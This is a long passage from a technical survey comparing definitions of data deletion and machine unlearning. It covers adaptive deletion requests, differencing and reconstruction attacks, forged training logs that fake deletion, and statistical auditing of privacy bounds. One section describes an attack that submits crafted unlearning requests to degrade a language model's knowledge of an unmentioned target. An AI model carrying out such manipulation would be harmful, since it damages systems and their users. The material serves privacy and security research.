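To compare the definitions, Cohen, Smith and colleagues apply them to four services. Private storage returns files only to the user who uploaded them. A bulletin board shows everyone the current posts. A batch machine-learning service collects records, trains a model once and publishes it. A public directory lets anyone look up a phone number, and reports each week how many different users have looked up a number so far.

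| Definition | Private storage | Bulletin board | Batch machine learning | Directory with statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion-as-confidentiality (Garg and colleagues) | Suitable | Too strict | Suitable | Too strict |
| Machine unlearning | Does not apply | Does not apply | Suitable | Does not apply |
| Simulatable deletion | Suitable | Too weak | Too weak | Too weak |
| Deletion-as-control | Suitable | Suitable | Suitable | Suitable |

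Deletion-as-confidentiality rules out the directory, as it does the board, because the directory shows one user's data to others. It can accept a published model only if the model barely depends on any one person and the bound is (ε, δ) instead of negligible, which the version in the table allows.

Simulatable deletion is too weak for the last three services because Z has usually seen what they publish. An operator could keep a published model unchanged no matter how much of Alice's record the model had memorised. The operator would still have to delete the training records if it had never shown them to anyone.

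Definitions of machine unlearning mention only datasets and models, so they don't apply to other systems. This is mostly a matter of wording, since history independence extends the same idea to storage and bulletin boards. That idea doesn't extend to the directory's statistics, however, if the operator still counts past users.

The directory needs two techniques. When a user leaves, the operator removes their listing from a history-independent table but doesn't change the count, because noise already hides each person's effect on it. Cohen, Smith and colleagues prove that this combination satisfies deletion-as-control. Their proof requires all but one part of the service to satisfy the definition perfectly and give deterministic replies. They have no general rule for combining services.

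They chose these four services to show how the definitions differ, and they say they are far from understanding what their own definition would mean for a service like Twitter.

The published sum from the first section also satisfies deletion-as-control. After Alice leaves, the service holds Bob's 4 and Carol's 12, as it would in the replay, but the differencing attack on the two totals still works. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues observe that retraining from scratch always satisfies both deletion-as-control and simulatable deletion, because the operator needs to store only the remaining records. So neither definition prevents the new model from revealing something about the people who stayed.

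### When confidentiality implies control

A service that hides Alice's data from everyone and keeps no trace of it should also satisfy deletion-as-control, the more permissive definition. Cohen, Smith and colleagues prove that (ε, δ)-deletion-as-confidentiality implies (ε, δ)-deletion-as-control if Y sends nothing to Z and asks for deletion only when Z tells it to.

They use two artificial services to show that neither condition can be dropped. The first service gives each user a secret channel number, and ignores Alice's deletion request if another user has sent it her number. Under deletion-as-confidentiality, Alice may not talk to Z, so no one else can learn the number. Under deletion-as-control, she can tell Bob, who sends it to the service, and the service then keeps her data in memory.

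The second service gives Alice a random number t between 1 and 1,000. If she asks for deletion when there are exactly t entries in memory, the service doesn't remove hers until someone next contacts it. Under deletion-as-confidentiality, Z decides when the run ends but isn't given t, so the probability that the run ends while the service is still holding the entry she asked it to delete is at most 0.001. Under deletion-as-control, Alice chooses when to ask, and the run ends as soon as the service has processed her request. She can wait until there are t entries and make the service fail every time.

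The definition as printed also requires a single simulator that works for every Z, but the proof needs a simulator that depends on how Z behaves. Suppose a service gives each new user a random bit, and Bob closes his account if he gets a 0. If he keeps the account, the simulator must give him a 1 to match the memory. If he closes it, the simulator in the proof picks his bit at random, so overall it gives him a 1 three quarters of the time instead of half. A simulator designed for Bob's rule can avoid this bias. Letting the simulator depend on Z, as many cryptographic definitions do, would repair the proof.

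### Passing without changing anything

Deletion-as-control allows some services to ignore deletion requests. In the simplest example, the service stores a random string of bits and flips a stored bit wherever an incoming message has a 1. It never replies. Suppose the string starts as 0110, Alice sends 1010 and Bob sends 0011. The service then stores 1111, and this doesn't change when Alice asks for deletion. The simulator can reproduce this state without Alice's message by choosing 1100 as the starting string, since Bob's 0011 turns 1100 into 1111. A starting string chosen this way is as random as the original, so the service satisfies the definition with ε = δ = 0.

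A differentially private model passes for a similar reason. Suppose 50 of the clinic's patients, including Alice, have the disease. The clinic adds noise of +3 and publishes 53. It then erases the records and leaves the 53 unchanged when Alice asks for deletion. In the replay, only 49 patients have the disease, so the noise must be +4 to reach 53. With the clinic's Laplace noise, these two values are almost equally likely, and ε is 0.1 as before.

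Cohen, Smith and colleagues prove that any (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm that runs once on a dataset satisfies deletion-as-control with the same ε and δ, provided the operator then erases the dataset. The operator never has to update the model.

They extend the result to models that keep learning as new people arrive. This needs a stronger guarantee called pan-privacy, which holds even if an attacker sees every release and inspects the memory once. The operator adds noise to its running totals when it creates them and again before each release, so the memory never contains an exact total. For convex losses, they derive an error of about d^(1/4)/√n, where d is the number of parameters and n the number of records received. With 10,000 parameters and a million records, the error is about 0.01, ignoring constants, logarithms and the effect of ε.

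The error does not grow with the number of deletions, unlike in methods that imitate retraining. But it measures how well the model fits all the records ever received, including deleted ones, so it may not show how well the model fits the records that remain. The guarantee also doesn't cover someone who deletes their data and later contributes again.

### Does an unchanged model count as deletion?

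Cohen, Smith and colleagues argue that a differentially private model satisfies deletion even if it is left unchanged, because there is almost nothing to remove. Guo and colleagues accepted unchanged private models under certified removal for much the same reason. Recital 26 of the GDPR offers some support because it exempts anonymous information. If differential privacy makes a model anonymous in the legal sense, the right to erasure doesn't extend to it. The US Census Bureau, Facebook and Google have relied on differential privacy to argue that data releases complied with privacy laws, but whether such releases still count as personal data is unresolved.

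Thudi and colleagues (2022) object to any definition that lets an operator do nothing and claim to have unlearned, and call such definitions "not well-defined". Cohen, Smith and colleagues disagree, and they are right on the formal point, because the definition states exactly which services pass. A model trained without enough noise fails whether or not its operator responds to requests. The objection is stronger in practice, because users can't tell from outside whether an operator's model needs no change or the operator is ignoring its obligations. They have to trust the operator's account of how it trained the model.

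A harder case is when everyone whose data went into a model asks for deletion. Retraining on no data would give a useless model, but a differentially private model may remain as accurate as before. Everything it learned from the data would still come from these people, though each contributed almost nothing. Cohen, Smith and colleagues accept this consequence and point out that the GDPR gives the right to erasure to individuals rather than groups.

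That answer is reasonable when people worry about what a model reveals about them, but it fails when the complaint is that a company profited from data it had no right to use. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled with the photo-sharing app Everalbum and required algorithmic disgorgement, meaning the company had to give up models built on improperly obtained data. Cohen, Smith and colleagues say that differential privacy should not shield a company from such an order, but Achille and colleagues (2023) write that differential privacy can in many ways be considered the "gold standard" of disgorgement.

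Group privacy can protect everyone who leaves if ε per record is small enough. Keeping the total ε at 0.1 for up to 1,000 departures would require noise of scale 10,000 in the clinic's count, which is workable for a count of millions of patients but not for fifty. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues also consider such a requirement too restrictive, because it rules out exact sums and bulletin boards.

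## Adaptive requests and repeated releases

Most of the definitions so far compare the result of a deletion with a single reference. Real services publish one model after another, and people who request deletion have often seen earlier models.

### Comparing releases from before and after

Chourasia and Shah use a threat model that excludes differencing attacks, which compare releases from before and after a deletion. They argue that the right to be forgotten does not cover attacks that rely on information published before the deletion request.

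This argument is incomplete because the old release may reveal little by itself. In the published-sum example, an attacker who knows neither Bob's nor Carol's number cannot work out Alice's 7 from the total of 23 until the service also publishes 16, and the service still controls that second release. If it waits until Bob has left too and then publishes 12, the attacker learns only that Alice's and Bob's numbers add up to 11.

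Cohen, Kohen and colleagues accept the risk to Alice for a different reason. They think she should be free to delete her data even if deletion exposes it, as long as her decision is informed. The operator would then have to warn her, since she is unlikely to know who kept the old total.

Neither argument applies to people who never asked for deletion. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attacks and notes that comparing the original model with the unlearned one also makes membership inference more accurate for retained examples.

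### Requests that depend on earlier models

People may ask for deletion because of what a model reveals. For example, researchers might publish an attack that identifies certain people in the training data, and those people might then ask the operator to delete their data. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) gave the first definition of unlearning for such adaptive requests.

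In their model, a "requester" stands for all the users together. The operator trains on a dataset and publishes something computed from the result, such as predictions. The requester sees everything published so far and chooses the next record to delete or add. The operator then updates the models and publishes again. An algorithm achieves (α, β, γ)-unlearning if, for every starting dataset, every requester and every step t, the following holds with probability at least 1 − γ over the requests. For every set S of possible models,

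Pr[unlearned models ∈ S | requests so far] ≤ e^α · Pr[Train(Dₜ) ∈ S] + β,

where Dₜ is the dataset after t requests. This is a one-sided (ε, δ) bound with α and β in place of ε and δ. The important change is the condition "requests so far". If the requester has learned something about the operator's random choices, the requests carry information about those choices, and the unlearned models may no longer look like freshly trained ones.

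Gupta and colleagues show this with SISA, a method that Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021. SISA splits the training data at random into shards, trains a separate model on each shard and combines their predictions by voting. To delete a record, the operator retrains only the model whose shard held it. If users choose their requests in advance, the result has exactly the distribution that full retraining would give.

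Suppose the data consists of 300 pairs of identical records, and the operator uses three shards. Each model is a lookup table that stores the labels of the records in its shard and returns a dummy answer for all others. The two copies in a pair land in different shards with probability 2/3. For about 200 pairs, two of the three models therefore return the correct label, and the ensemble outputs it by majority vote. For the other 100, both copies are in one shard, so only one model returns the correct label and the ensemble gets it wrong.

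A requester who sees the ensemble's answers can delete the 200 pairs it labels correctly. The ensemble then mislabels every remaining record, whereas retraining would split those records at random again and label about two-thirds of them correctly. Gupta and colleagues prove that this difference makes the method fail for every α if β and γ are below 1/4. They also list the grouped k-means algorithm of Ginart and colleagues as lacking a guarantee for adaptive requests, since it too reuses a random split.

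Methods that use no randomness, or draw it only after the request arrives, do not have this problem. One example is the Newton step of Sekhari and colleagues, which adds its noise at deletion. Gupta and colleagues also put the method of Guo and colleagues in this group, but that method draws its noise during training, so this reasoning does not cover it.

### Hiding the operator's random choices

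Gupta and colleagues extend the guarantee to other methods by applying differential privacy to the operator's random choices instead of the training data. If the published outputs reveal little about how the operator split the data, then requests based on those outputs cannot depend much on the split. For the proof, they suppose that the operator redraws its random choices after each request, from their distribution given the requests so far. Differential privacy keeps this distribution close to the original one, under which the guarantee for requests chosen in advance applies.

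The resulting bounds are weak. With k shards and a privacy parameter ε, α is about ε²k, while β and γ are at least about e^(−ε²k/2), ignoring constants. For β to be as low as 0.01, ε²k must be about 9.2, which makes e^α about 10,000. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their constants will not give useful guarantees in most realistic settings. Each prediction also uses some of the privacy budget, and the operator must retrain everything when the budget runs out. With ε = 0.5, δ = 0.000001 and a privacy parameter of 0.01 for each prediction, the operator can make 22 predictions between retrainings under their formula.

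They also attacked SISA with neural networks on three image datasets. The attacker could see the model for each shard and guessed that an image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident of the correct label. It then deleted the images it had assigned to half of the shards. With full retraining, the models for those shards would be less accurate than the others half the time. Under SISA, the frequency differed detectably from one half, so the models could be distinguished from fully retrained ones. Adding modest noise during training removed the detectable difference and reduced accuracy slightly, although the noise was far too small for the theorem to apply. This result covers only one attack and doesn't guarantee protection against others.

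### When the remaining records reveal the deleted one

Gupta and colleagues still define unlearning by comparison with retraining. Chourasia and Shah found that even perfect retraining can reveal a deleted record when requests are adaptive. In their example, a service publishes the sum of its records. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does. An attacker knows this rule and wants to find out whether one record was −1 or 1.

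| | If the record is −1 | If the record is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting data | −2, −1, 2 | −2, 1, 2 |
| First sum | −1 | 1 |
| Records deleted | −2 and −1 | 1 and 2 |
| Remaining data | 2 | −2 |
| New sum | 2 | −2 |

The attacker sees only the new sum. If it is 2, the record was −1, and if it is −2, the record was 1. The attacker doesn't need the first sum or the list of requests, so this is not a differencing attack.

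Retraining doesn't help here because the deleted record helped determine which records remained, so the retain set still contains information about that record. In a more realistic case, a model might reveal that a particular person was in its training data, and many members of that person's group might then ask for deletion. The group's low representation in the next model could reveal the person's affiliation.

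In Chourasia and Shah's second example, the service publishes the median of the records. A requester sees the median and replaces randomly chosen records with copies of that value. When the owner of the original median record later deletes it, the published median usually stays the same and so still reveals the deleted value. If the deletion happens at step 13, the probability of this is at least 99.9%.

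Deletion-as-control permits both outcomes, because its replay repeats whatever other users sent. Chourasia and Shah treat both outcomes as failures. The disagreement is about whether an operator is responsible for how other people reacted to Alice's data while it was public. For copies that others made deliberately, deletion-as-control seems closer to what an operator can reasonably promise. The sum is a harder case, because the people who left did not intend to preserve anything about the deleted record.

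### Leaks spread over many releases

A guarantee that holds for each release can also fail over a long series of releases, even if everyone chooses their requests in advance. This can happen when the operator keeps a secret state that the guarantee does not cover, which the definition of Neel and colleagues allows.

Chourasia and Shah construct a service that publishes how many of its records have some property, plus Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. The service also keeps a secret count of the deleted records that had the property. At step j, it divides this count by j and adds the result to the published number. The added amount is always between 0 and 1, so each release stays within the permitted ε of a retrained one. But a deleted record with the property shifts every later release, by 1/j at step j.

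An attacker can't necessarily identify the record eventually, even though the worst-case leaks of ε/j from each release j add up to infinity. The attacker rarely sees the worst case, and the average evidence per release shrinks roughly as 1/j². With ε = 0.1, an attacker who sees every release forever can correctly guess whether the record had the property at most about 53.2% of the time.

A different service does leak everything, so the theorem's warning is still correct. Suppose the service adds 1 to every later release if the first deleted record had the property, and 0 if it did not. Each release again meets the bound. With ε = 0.1, an attacker who knows the remaining records can average 10,000 releases to cancel most of the noise, then guess whether the deleted record had the property with more than 99.9% accuracy. Chourasia and Shah prevent such leaks by requiring the operator to publish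 everything it keeps about past data, so that no secret state can carry information from one release to the next.

### A reference that does not use the deleted record

Chourasia and Shah's replacement definition, whose reference need not be retraining, is designed for adaptive requests. They treat each deletion as the replacement of a record by another value, which keeps the size of the dataset fixed. Let Q be a requester who sees at most p earlier releases. For every Q and every step i, there must be a random procedure π such that, for every starting dataset D₀,

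R_q(model after request i ‖ π(D₀ with the deleted record replaced)) ≤ ε,

where R_q is the Rényi divergence of order q. The procedure π may depend on how the requester behaves, but never receives the deleted record.

The sum with the sign rule fails this definition. Once the operator has replaced the unknown record, the two starting datasets become identical, so π must produce the same distribution for both. No distribution can be close to both one that always gives 2 and one that always gives −2.

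If an algorithm satisfies the definition, an attacker who sees only the releases after a deletion has an advantage of at most √(2ε) in distinguishing two possible values of the deleted record. This advantage is the difference between two probabilities, and for ε = 0.01 it is at most about 0.14.

The definition also requires the operator to protect people who are still in the dataset. Suppose a test on the first model distinguishes two possible values of Alice's record with advantage a. A requester can run this test and then change the other records to form one of two datasets, depending on the result. If a test on the later model distinguishes those datasets with advantage a, the attacker can still learn about Alice with advantage a² after her deletion. For a = 0.5, this advantage is 0.25, and the service cannot meet the definition with an ε below about 0.03.

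Differential privacy for the remaining records is also enough to extend a guarantee from requests chosen in advance to adaptive ones. Suppose a service meets the definition with ε₁ for requests chosen in advance, and is differentially private for the remaining records with ε₂ on the Rényi scale. Then it meets the definition with ε₁ + pε₂ for adaptive requests, where p is the number of releases the requester sees. With ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.1 and ten releases, the total is 1.01.

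Chourasia and Shah use noisy gradient descent to achieve both kinds of protection. After a deletion, the operator continues training on the updated dataset and adds noise at every step. The noise protects the remaining records and gradually erases the influence of the deleted ones. For convex losses, the number of steps needed to meet the deletion bound is 4κ · ln(ε₂/ε₁), where κ measures how unevenly the loss curves. With κ = 10, ε₂ = 1 and ε₁ = 0.01, 185 steps are enough, regardless of how many records the request removes. Keeping the model accurate after a large request may take more steps.

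The privacy requirement rules out some ordinary services. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues consider a bulletin board where a requester reads Alice's post and then deletes it. The requester next deletes Bob's post if Alice's mentioned him, and Charlie's otherwise. The remaining posts reveal whether Alice mentioned Bob, so no procedure that lacks her post can reproduce them in both cases.

### Exposing people who did not ask for deletion

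Cohen, Kohen and colleagues focus mainly on the people whose data remains after a deletion. They show how a deletion can expose someone else's data, using the example of a service that publishes the median of 23 numbers. Ten of the numbers are 0, twelve are 1, and the remaining number, w, is either 1/4 or 3/4. The median is the twelfth number in order, which is 1, so publishing it reveals nothing about w.

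The attacker owns one of the 1s and asks for its deletion, which leaves 22 numbers. For an even number of records, the service publishes the lower of the two middle values, which is now the eleventh number, w. The attacker now knows the exact value of w, even though its owner did nothing. Retraining causes the leak, since the new median is exactly what a fresh calculation would give.

The same thing can happen in clustering. Suppose a service divides numbers into two clusters and publishes the average of each. Deleting a large number pulls the upper average down, and a number near the boundary may move from the lower cluster to the upper one. If the lower cluster had five numbers averaging 4 and now has four averaging 3.5, the number that moved is 20 − 14 = 6. The attacker also needs to know the cluster sizes. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues found that an attacker can often work these out from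 the averages, and in their simulations the attack recovered several numbers that the attacker did not control.

*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) cites an experiment on neural networks by Carlini and colleagues. After they removed the training examples most vulnerable to membership inference, other examples became more vulnerable.

### Reconstructing a dataset through deletions

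The median reveals somebody's exact value even without deletions, which could explain the leak in the median example. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues therefore looked for a task without this problem, and proved that one exists. An operator can perform it once on a fixed dataset with differential privacy, but if the operator keeps giving accurate answers after every deletion, an attacker who controls some of the records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset. The number of records the attacker must control can grow arbitrarily slowly as the dataset grows.

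The proof uses an older attack by Dwork and Yekhanin based on counting questions, such as "how many of records 1, 4 and 7 are in the dataset?" For n possible records, there are n fixed questions whose answers reveal almost all the records present if the errors are well below √n. An operator can add enough noise to answer a few of these questions privately, but cannot answer all of them accurately without revealing the data. The attacker uses deletions to make the operator answer one question after another.

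In a simple version of the attack, the operator publishes an approximate count of the values whose number of copies leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. Each value from 1 to n occurs at most once in the private data, and the attacker has added 3n copies of every value. To ask about a group of values, the attacker deletes two copies of each. For a value in the group, the number of copies now leaves remainder 2 if the value is in the private data and 1 if it isn't. For values outside the group, the remainder is 0 or 1. The published count is therefore approximately the number of private records in the group. The attacker then deletes one more copy of each value in the group, which resets the remainders for the next question.

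This version requires 3n² records under the attacker's control. The final proof uses a task with placeholder records to reduce the number:

1. The number of placeholders in the dataset determines which batch of t counting questions the operator must answer about the other records.
2. The attacker owns all the placeholders and deletes 3k of them at a time, which moves the operator to the next batch. The margin k lets the operator choose the right batch from a noisy count, so that this choice is private too.
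3. After n/t rounds, the attacker has approximate answers to all n questions and reconstructs the dataset.

The attacker needs 3kn/t placeholders. In theory this number can be very small relative to n, but the theorem is asymptotic. Suppose there are n = 1,000,000 possible records, and the operator uses ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001. Batches of t = 100 questions keep the typical error at about 150, well below √n = 1,000. If the operator may choose the wrong batch 0.5% of the time, k is about 11, and the attacker needs about 330,000 placeholders, or about a third of n.

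The task is also artificial, since few services would choose what to publish based on the number of dummy records. The theorem proves that no definition satisfied by perfect retraining can rule out this kind of leak, but it doesn't show that retraining an ordinary classifier causes one.

### Safety for undeleted data

Cohen, Kohen and colleagues propose a definition that protects only the remaining records. The first release may reveal anything, and the attacker may know the deleted values, but later releases must reveal nothing more about those remaining records.

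In the simplest version, the attacker chooses the deletions in advance. Let A(D) be the first release and A(D, y₁, …, yᵢ) the release after the deletion of y₁ to yᵢ. The service is k-undeleted-safe if there is a simulator such that, for every dataset D of a given size and every sequence of at most k different records from D,

Sim(A(D), y₁, …, yₘ) ≈ (A(D), A(D, y₁), …, A(D, y₁, …, yₘ)).

Here m is the number of deletions, and ≈ can mean statistical closeness, computational indistinguishability or an (ε, δ) bound. The simulator has to reproduce the whole series of releases jointly.

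The exact sum passes because the simulator, given the first total of 23 and Alice's 7, can subtract and output 23 and 16, as the service does. The exact median fails because the simulator has to output w as the next release, but the first median of 1 and the deleted value of 1 that it receives are the same whether w is 1/4 or 3/4. For at least one of the two datasets, it is therefore right at most half the time.

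Two stronger versions cover adaptive attackers. In one, the attacker controls a fixed set of at most k records and chooses which to delete next after seeing each release. The attacker may also have side information about the other records, and the simulator receives the same information. In the other, the attacker can take over records during the attack and learns each record's value when it does. The simulator can also take over records, but it never sees the updated releases. The final comparison includes the list of records taken over, so the simulator cannot learn more values than the real attacker did.

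The sum also satisfies these versions, because each new total can be computed from the first total and the deleted values. Similarly, a bulletin board satisfies them because anyone who saw the original board and knows which posts the users deleted can work out what is left.

An operator can combine this property with differential privacy by publishing one noisy sum and then subtracting each deleted number exactly. The noise in the first release protects the remaining people throughout, and the error does not grow with the number of deletions. Protecting the deleted people as well would require error that grows at least logarithmically with that number. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues apply the same method to Cao and Yang's systems, such as the naive Bayes spam filter, by adding noise to the original counts and updating them with each deletion. For the median, the operator can publish noisy counts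 of how many numbers fall in each range and update those counts with each deletion.

Undeleted-data safety does not require a service to delete anything. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues point out that a service satisfies the definition if it publishes the exact median once and ignores every deletion request. So does a service that publishes its entire dataset at the start, because it has nothing left to reveal. An operator who adopts this definition therefore needs another one to ensure deletion, and the first release needs its own privacy protection.

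### Why separate releases are not enough

Cohen, Kohen and colleagues object that Chourasia and Shah's definition tests one release at a time, although releases that are harmless separately can reveal information together. In their example, the service first publishes a random string of bits, z. When Alice deletes her record x, the service flips the bits of z wherever x has a 1 and publishes the result. If z is 0011 and x is 0101, the new string is 0110. Each string is uniformly random by itself, but anyone who has both can recover x by comparing them.

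The example is a counterexample to definitions for requests chosen in advance. However, it does not satisfy Chourasia and Shah's definition for adaptive requests if the service handles later requests in the same way. Suppose each record is a single bit, and a requester who sees z deletes a record equal to z. The next release is then always 0, and the one after that equals the next deleted record. If the service instead returns a blank output for every request after the first deletion, each release satisfies the definition, and the first two still reveal x.

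Chourasia and Shah could reply that they deliberately excluded attackers who hold a release from before the deletion. The objection is more serious when the leak affects someone whose record was not deleted. In a variant by Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, the service flips the bits using y, a randomly chosen remaining record, instead of x, so the two releases together reveal y. Undeleted-data safety permits the original version, which exposes only Alice, but rules out this variant because the simulator would have to produce the second string from z and x without knowing y.

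### How realistic is the adaptive attacker?

These counterexamples work only if requesters react to releases in a way the attacker can predict, or if the attacker controls many records. Two papers from 2026 examine what such requesters could achieve, using simulated requests rather than data on real users' behavior.

Cianfarani and Cohen distinguish two abilities an attacker might have. An adaptive requester sees the updated model after each deletion. A collective requester knows the whole training set, as members of an organisation might if they pooled their information. Their "nonadaptive" requesters may still see the first model, so the sign rule in Chourasia and Shah's example would count as nonadaptive under their definition.

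The requesters try to make the model less accurate. In one example, two groups each make up half the population, and the model fails on a group only if every record from it has been deleted. The requester can delete as many records as half the dataset's expected size. A collective requester knows which group is smaller and can remove a whole group about three-quarters of the time, while an individual requester has to guess and succeeds about half the time. Pooling information increases the expected damage by a factor of 1.5. The largest benefit found for individuals who could watch the model change was a factor of about 1.06.

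If the operator retrains from scratch, a collective requester with unlimited computing power gains nothing by watching the model change. The final model depends only on which records remain, so the requester can plan the best set of deletions at the start.

They also trained image classifiers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and deleted 9,000 of them in batches of 1,000, retraining after each batch. Random deletions reduced test accuracy to 83.2%. A collective requester who ranked the images once by their estimated value to the model reduced it to 81.6%, and one who recalculated the ranking after each batch reduced it to 62.7%. Watching has no benefit in principle for a collective requester, so the drop to 62.7% probably reflects a better search for damaging deletions. Requesters who acted on the model's confidence or on membership inference scores gained almost nothing from adapting. The adaptive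 ranking did much less harm when the operator used an approximate method called SCRUB instead of retraining.

Li and colleagues study unlearning requests meant to damage a language model's knowledge of a target that the requests never mention. Their attacker looks for people, places or other entities that the model represents in a similar way to the target, then asks the operator to unlearn them. The operator's checks confirm that the requested entities are gone, but don't cover the target.

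The experiments tested two unlearning methods on two language models, and the attacker could request the removal of entities from a pool of 100,000. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 1. On average, the attack lowered the target's score by 0.331 and the scores of unrelated entities by 0.082. The same number of randomly chosen requests lowered the target's score by only 0.052. An attacker without access to the model's parameters could use a related model to choose the requests. When the related model was small, the target's score fell by 0.090 to 0.168.

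This attack exploits a different weakness from the earlier counterexamples. Both unlearning methods change the parameters directly, and the damage spreads through representations that entities share. Retraining would keep the training data about the target, so it would probably preserve most of that knowledge, although Li and colleagues did not test this. If so, an unlearned model that closely matched the retrained one would avoid much of the damage. The attacker chooses all its requests before seeing any unlearned model, so the attack isn't adaptive in the sense of Gupta and colleagues. The attack also needs an operator who lets one user request the removal of many unrelated entities, whereas erasure laws generally give people rights over their own data.

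An operator can limit adaptive requests by collecting them for a period, processing them together and publishing only the final model. The attacker then sees fewer releases, but so do honest users. Cianfarani and Cohen give the example of Bob, who checks the first model, finds none of his personal information in its answers and doesn't ask for deletion. After the operator processes everyone else's requests, the final model repeats his information, and he can no longer have it removed.

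## What inspecting a model can and cannot prove

Most definitions of unlearning restrict the probabilities with which an algorithm produces different models. An auditor checking an operator's claim usually has only one model sampled from those probabilities. In the earlier example, the auditor cannot tell from model A alone whether the operator retrained or returns A whenever the forget set contains Alice's record.

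Inspection can sometimes confirm or refute a claim of exact unlearning. Anyone who knows Bob's 4 and Carol's 12 can check that the published sum is 16, the only result retraining could produce. A model that retraining could never produce refutes the claim. For neural networks, however, even a full record of training may not settle whether the operator used a particular example.

### The forging argument

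Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the operator picks a small batch of examples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a short way against that average. Because the update depends only on the batch's average gradient, different batches can produce the same update.

Suppose a one-parameter model has the loss ½(w − z)² on a data point z, starts at w = 0 and uses a step size of 0.1. One gradient step on a batch with Alice's 7 and Dave's 9, which average 8, moves w to 0.8. A batch with Bob's 4 and Carol's 12 also averages 8 and moves w to 0.8.

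*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) turned this into an attack. The operator must give a verifier a training log listing the parameters after each step and the batch that produced them. The verifier recomputes every step and accepts the log if each result is within a tolerance τ of the listed parameters. To fake a deletion, the operator replaces every batch that contains Alice's record with one that doesn't but gives almost the same update. The model is unchanged, but no batch in the log now contains Alice's record.

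Thudi and colleagues prove that such replacements exist if the operator can use batches of any size and draw unlimited data. An average over b examples has variance σ²/b, where σ² is the variance for one example, so two large random batches give similar updates. The probability that an update is more than τ/2 from its mean is at most 4σ²/(bτ²). If σ² is 0.0001 and τ is 10⁻⁸, this bound guarantees nothing until the batch has more than four trillion examples. An operator can instead search for a good batch. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they drew many random batches without the target example and kept the best one. With batches of 1,000, the error was about 10⁻⁶.

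Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm, not of a model's parameters. Forging refutes definitions that require only that retraining could have produced the model, such as Cao and Yang's for randomised training. It doesn't refute definitions that compare whole distributions, because ordinary retraining picks its batches at random and might almost never pick the forged ones. Thudi and colleagues argue that the operator could change how it samples batches until the distributions match, but that would replace the training procedure that these definitions use as their reference.

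### How exact can a forgery be?

The attack works only if the verifier tolerates some error. Computers round sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and graphics processors often change the order between runs. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured this rounding noise and compared it with the errors from forging. For a small network on MNIST, recomputing a step on the same type of processor changed the parameters by about 10⁻⁸. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors at the usual 32-bit precision were at least 10,000 times larger than the noise for every model they tested.

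Replacing one example in a large batch is easier. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, forging one example in a batch of 100 sometimes gave errors no larger than the rounding noise. But the forger has to succeed at every training step that used the example, and errors were larger when the model still had a high loss on the example, as is common early in training.

The verifier's choice of tolerance therefore matters. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta and colleagues (2023) gave conditions under which no other batch from the available data could have produced a given step, and found that these conditions held at every checkpoint they sampled. They would have the verifier accept no error. Suliman and colleagues confirmed that recomputation can be exact on the original hardware with deterministic settings, but honest steps differed by up to 10⁻⁶ on a different processor.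 A verifier who allows for this difference accepts errors as large as the smallest that Thudi and colleagues reported.

An operator might also invent training examples instead of searching for real ones. Suliman and colleagues prove that, for fully connected networks, no two single examples with ordinary class labels give the same gradient. But if a batch has b examples, each with d inputs, and the first hidden layer has h neurons, then infinitely many other batches give exactly the same gradient whenever db > h(d + b). For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, and 100 hidden neurons, this holds for batches of 115 or more. However, the invented images generally contain values that no real pixel can have, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding valid ones is computationally infeasible.

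*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) shows that suitable replacement examples occupy a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. Its bound on their volume shrinks with the tolerance τ as τ^((d−r)/2), where r counts the directions in which changing the input barely changes the gradient. With d = 102 and r = 2, halving τ divides the bound by 2⁵⁰. Random data will therefore almost never contain a forgery, and an auditor could look for unnatural examples in the log. The bound is weaker evidence against a forger who searches deliberately, and it doesn't help if the dataset already contains a near-copy of Alice's record.

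The replies make it unlikely that the known attacks would fool a careful verifier who has the full log, the data and suitable hardware. The replies don't help someone who has only the final model. Checking every step also takes about as much computation as the training.

### From attack rates to a lower bound on ε

An auditor who can run the training and unlearning algorithms many times can test a claim about distributions. Suppose an attack answers "unlearned" for a fraction p of unlearned models (the true-positive rate) and a fraction q of retrained models (the false-positive rate). An (ε, δ) bound requires p ≤ e^ε · q + δ, so

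ε ≥ ln((p − δ)/q).

For example, an auditor produces 1,000 models of each kind, and the attack answers "unlearned" for 300 of the unlearned models and 100 of the retrained ones. If δ is negligible, the observed rates suggest that ε is at least ln(0.30/0.10) = 1.10. But both rates are estimates. The Clopper–Pearson method, which calculates confidence limits for a proportion directly from the binomial distribution, puts p above 27.2% and q below 12.0%, with at least 95% confidence in both together. The auditor can therefore conclude that

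ε ≥ ln(0.272/0.120) ≈ 0.81.

This refutes a claim that ε = 0.5, but not a claim that ε = 1.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, used the same calculation to find a bug in a training program that was supposed to be differentially private with ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001. They trained 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus one mislabelled image. The attack answered "member" if a model's loss on that image was below a threshold. It did so for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of the others. From these counts, p was at least 4.491% and q at most 0.274%, with a chance of error below 10⁻¹⁰, so ε had to be more than 2.79. The bug was that the program added too little noise, by a factor equal to the batch size.

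They chose the image and the threshold using separate models, which they then discarded. If an auditor tries many attacks on the same models and reports the best result, the confidence limits are no longer valid.

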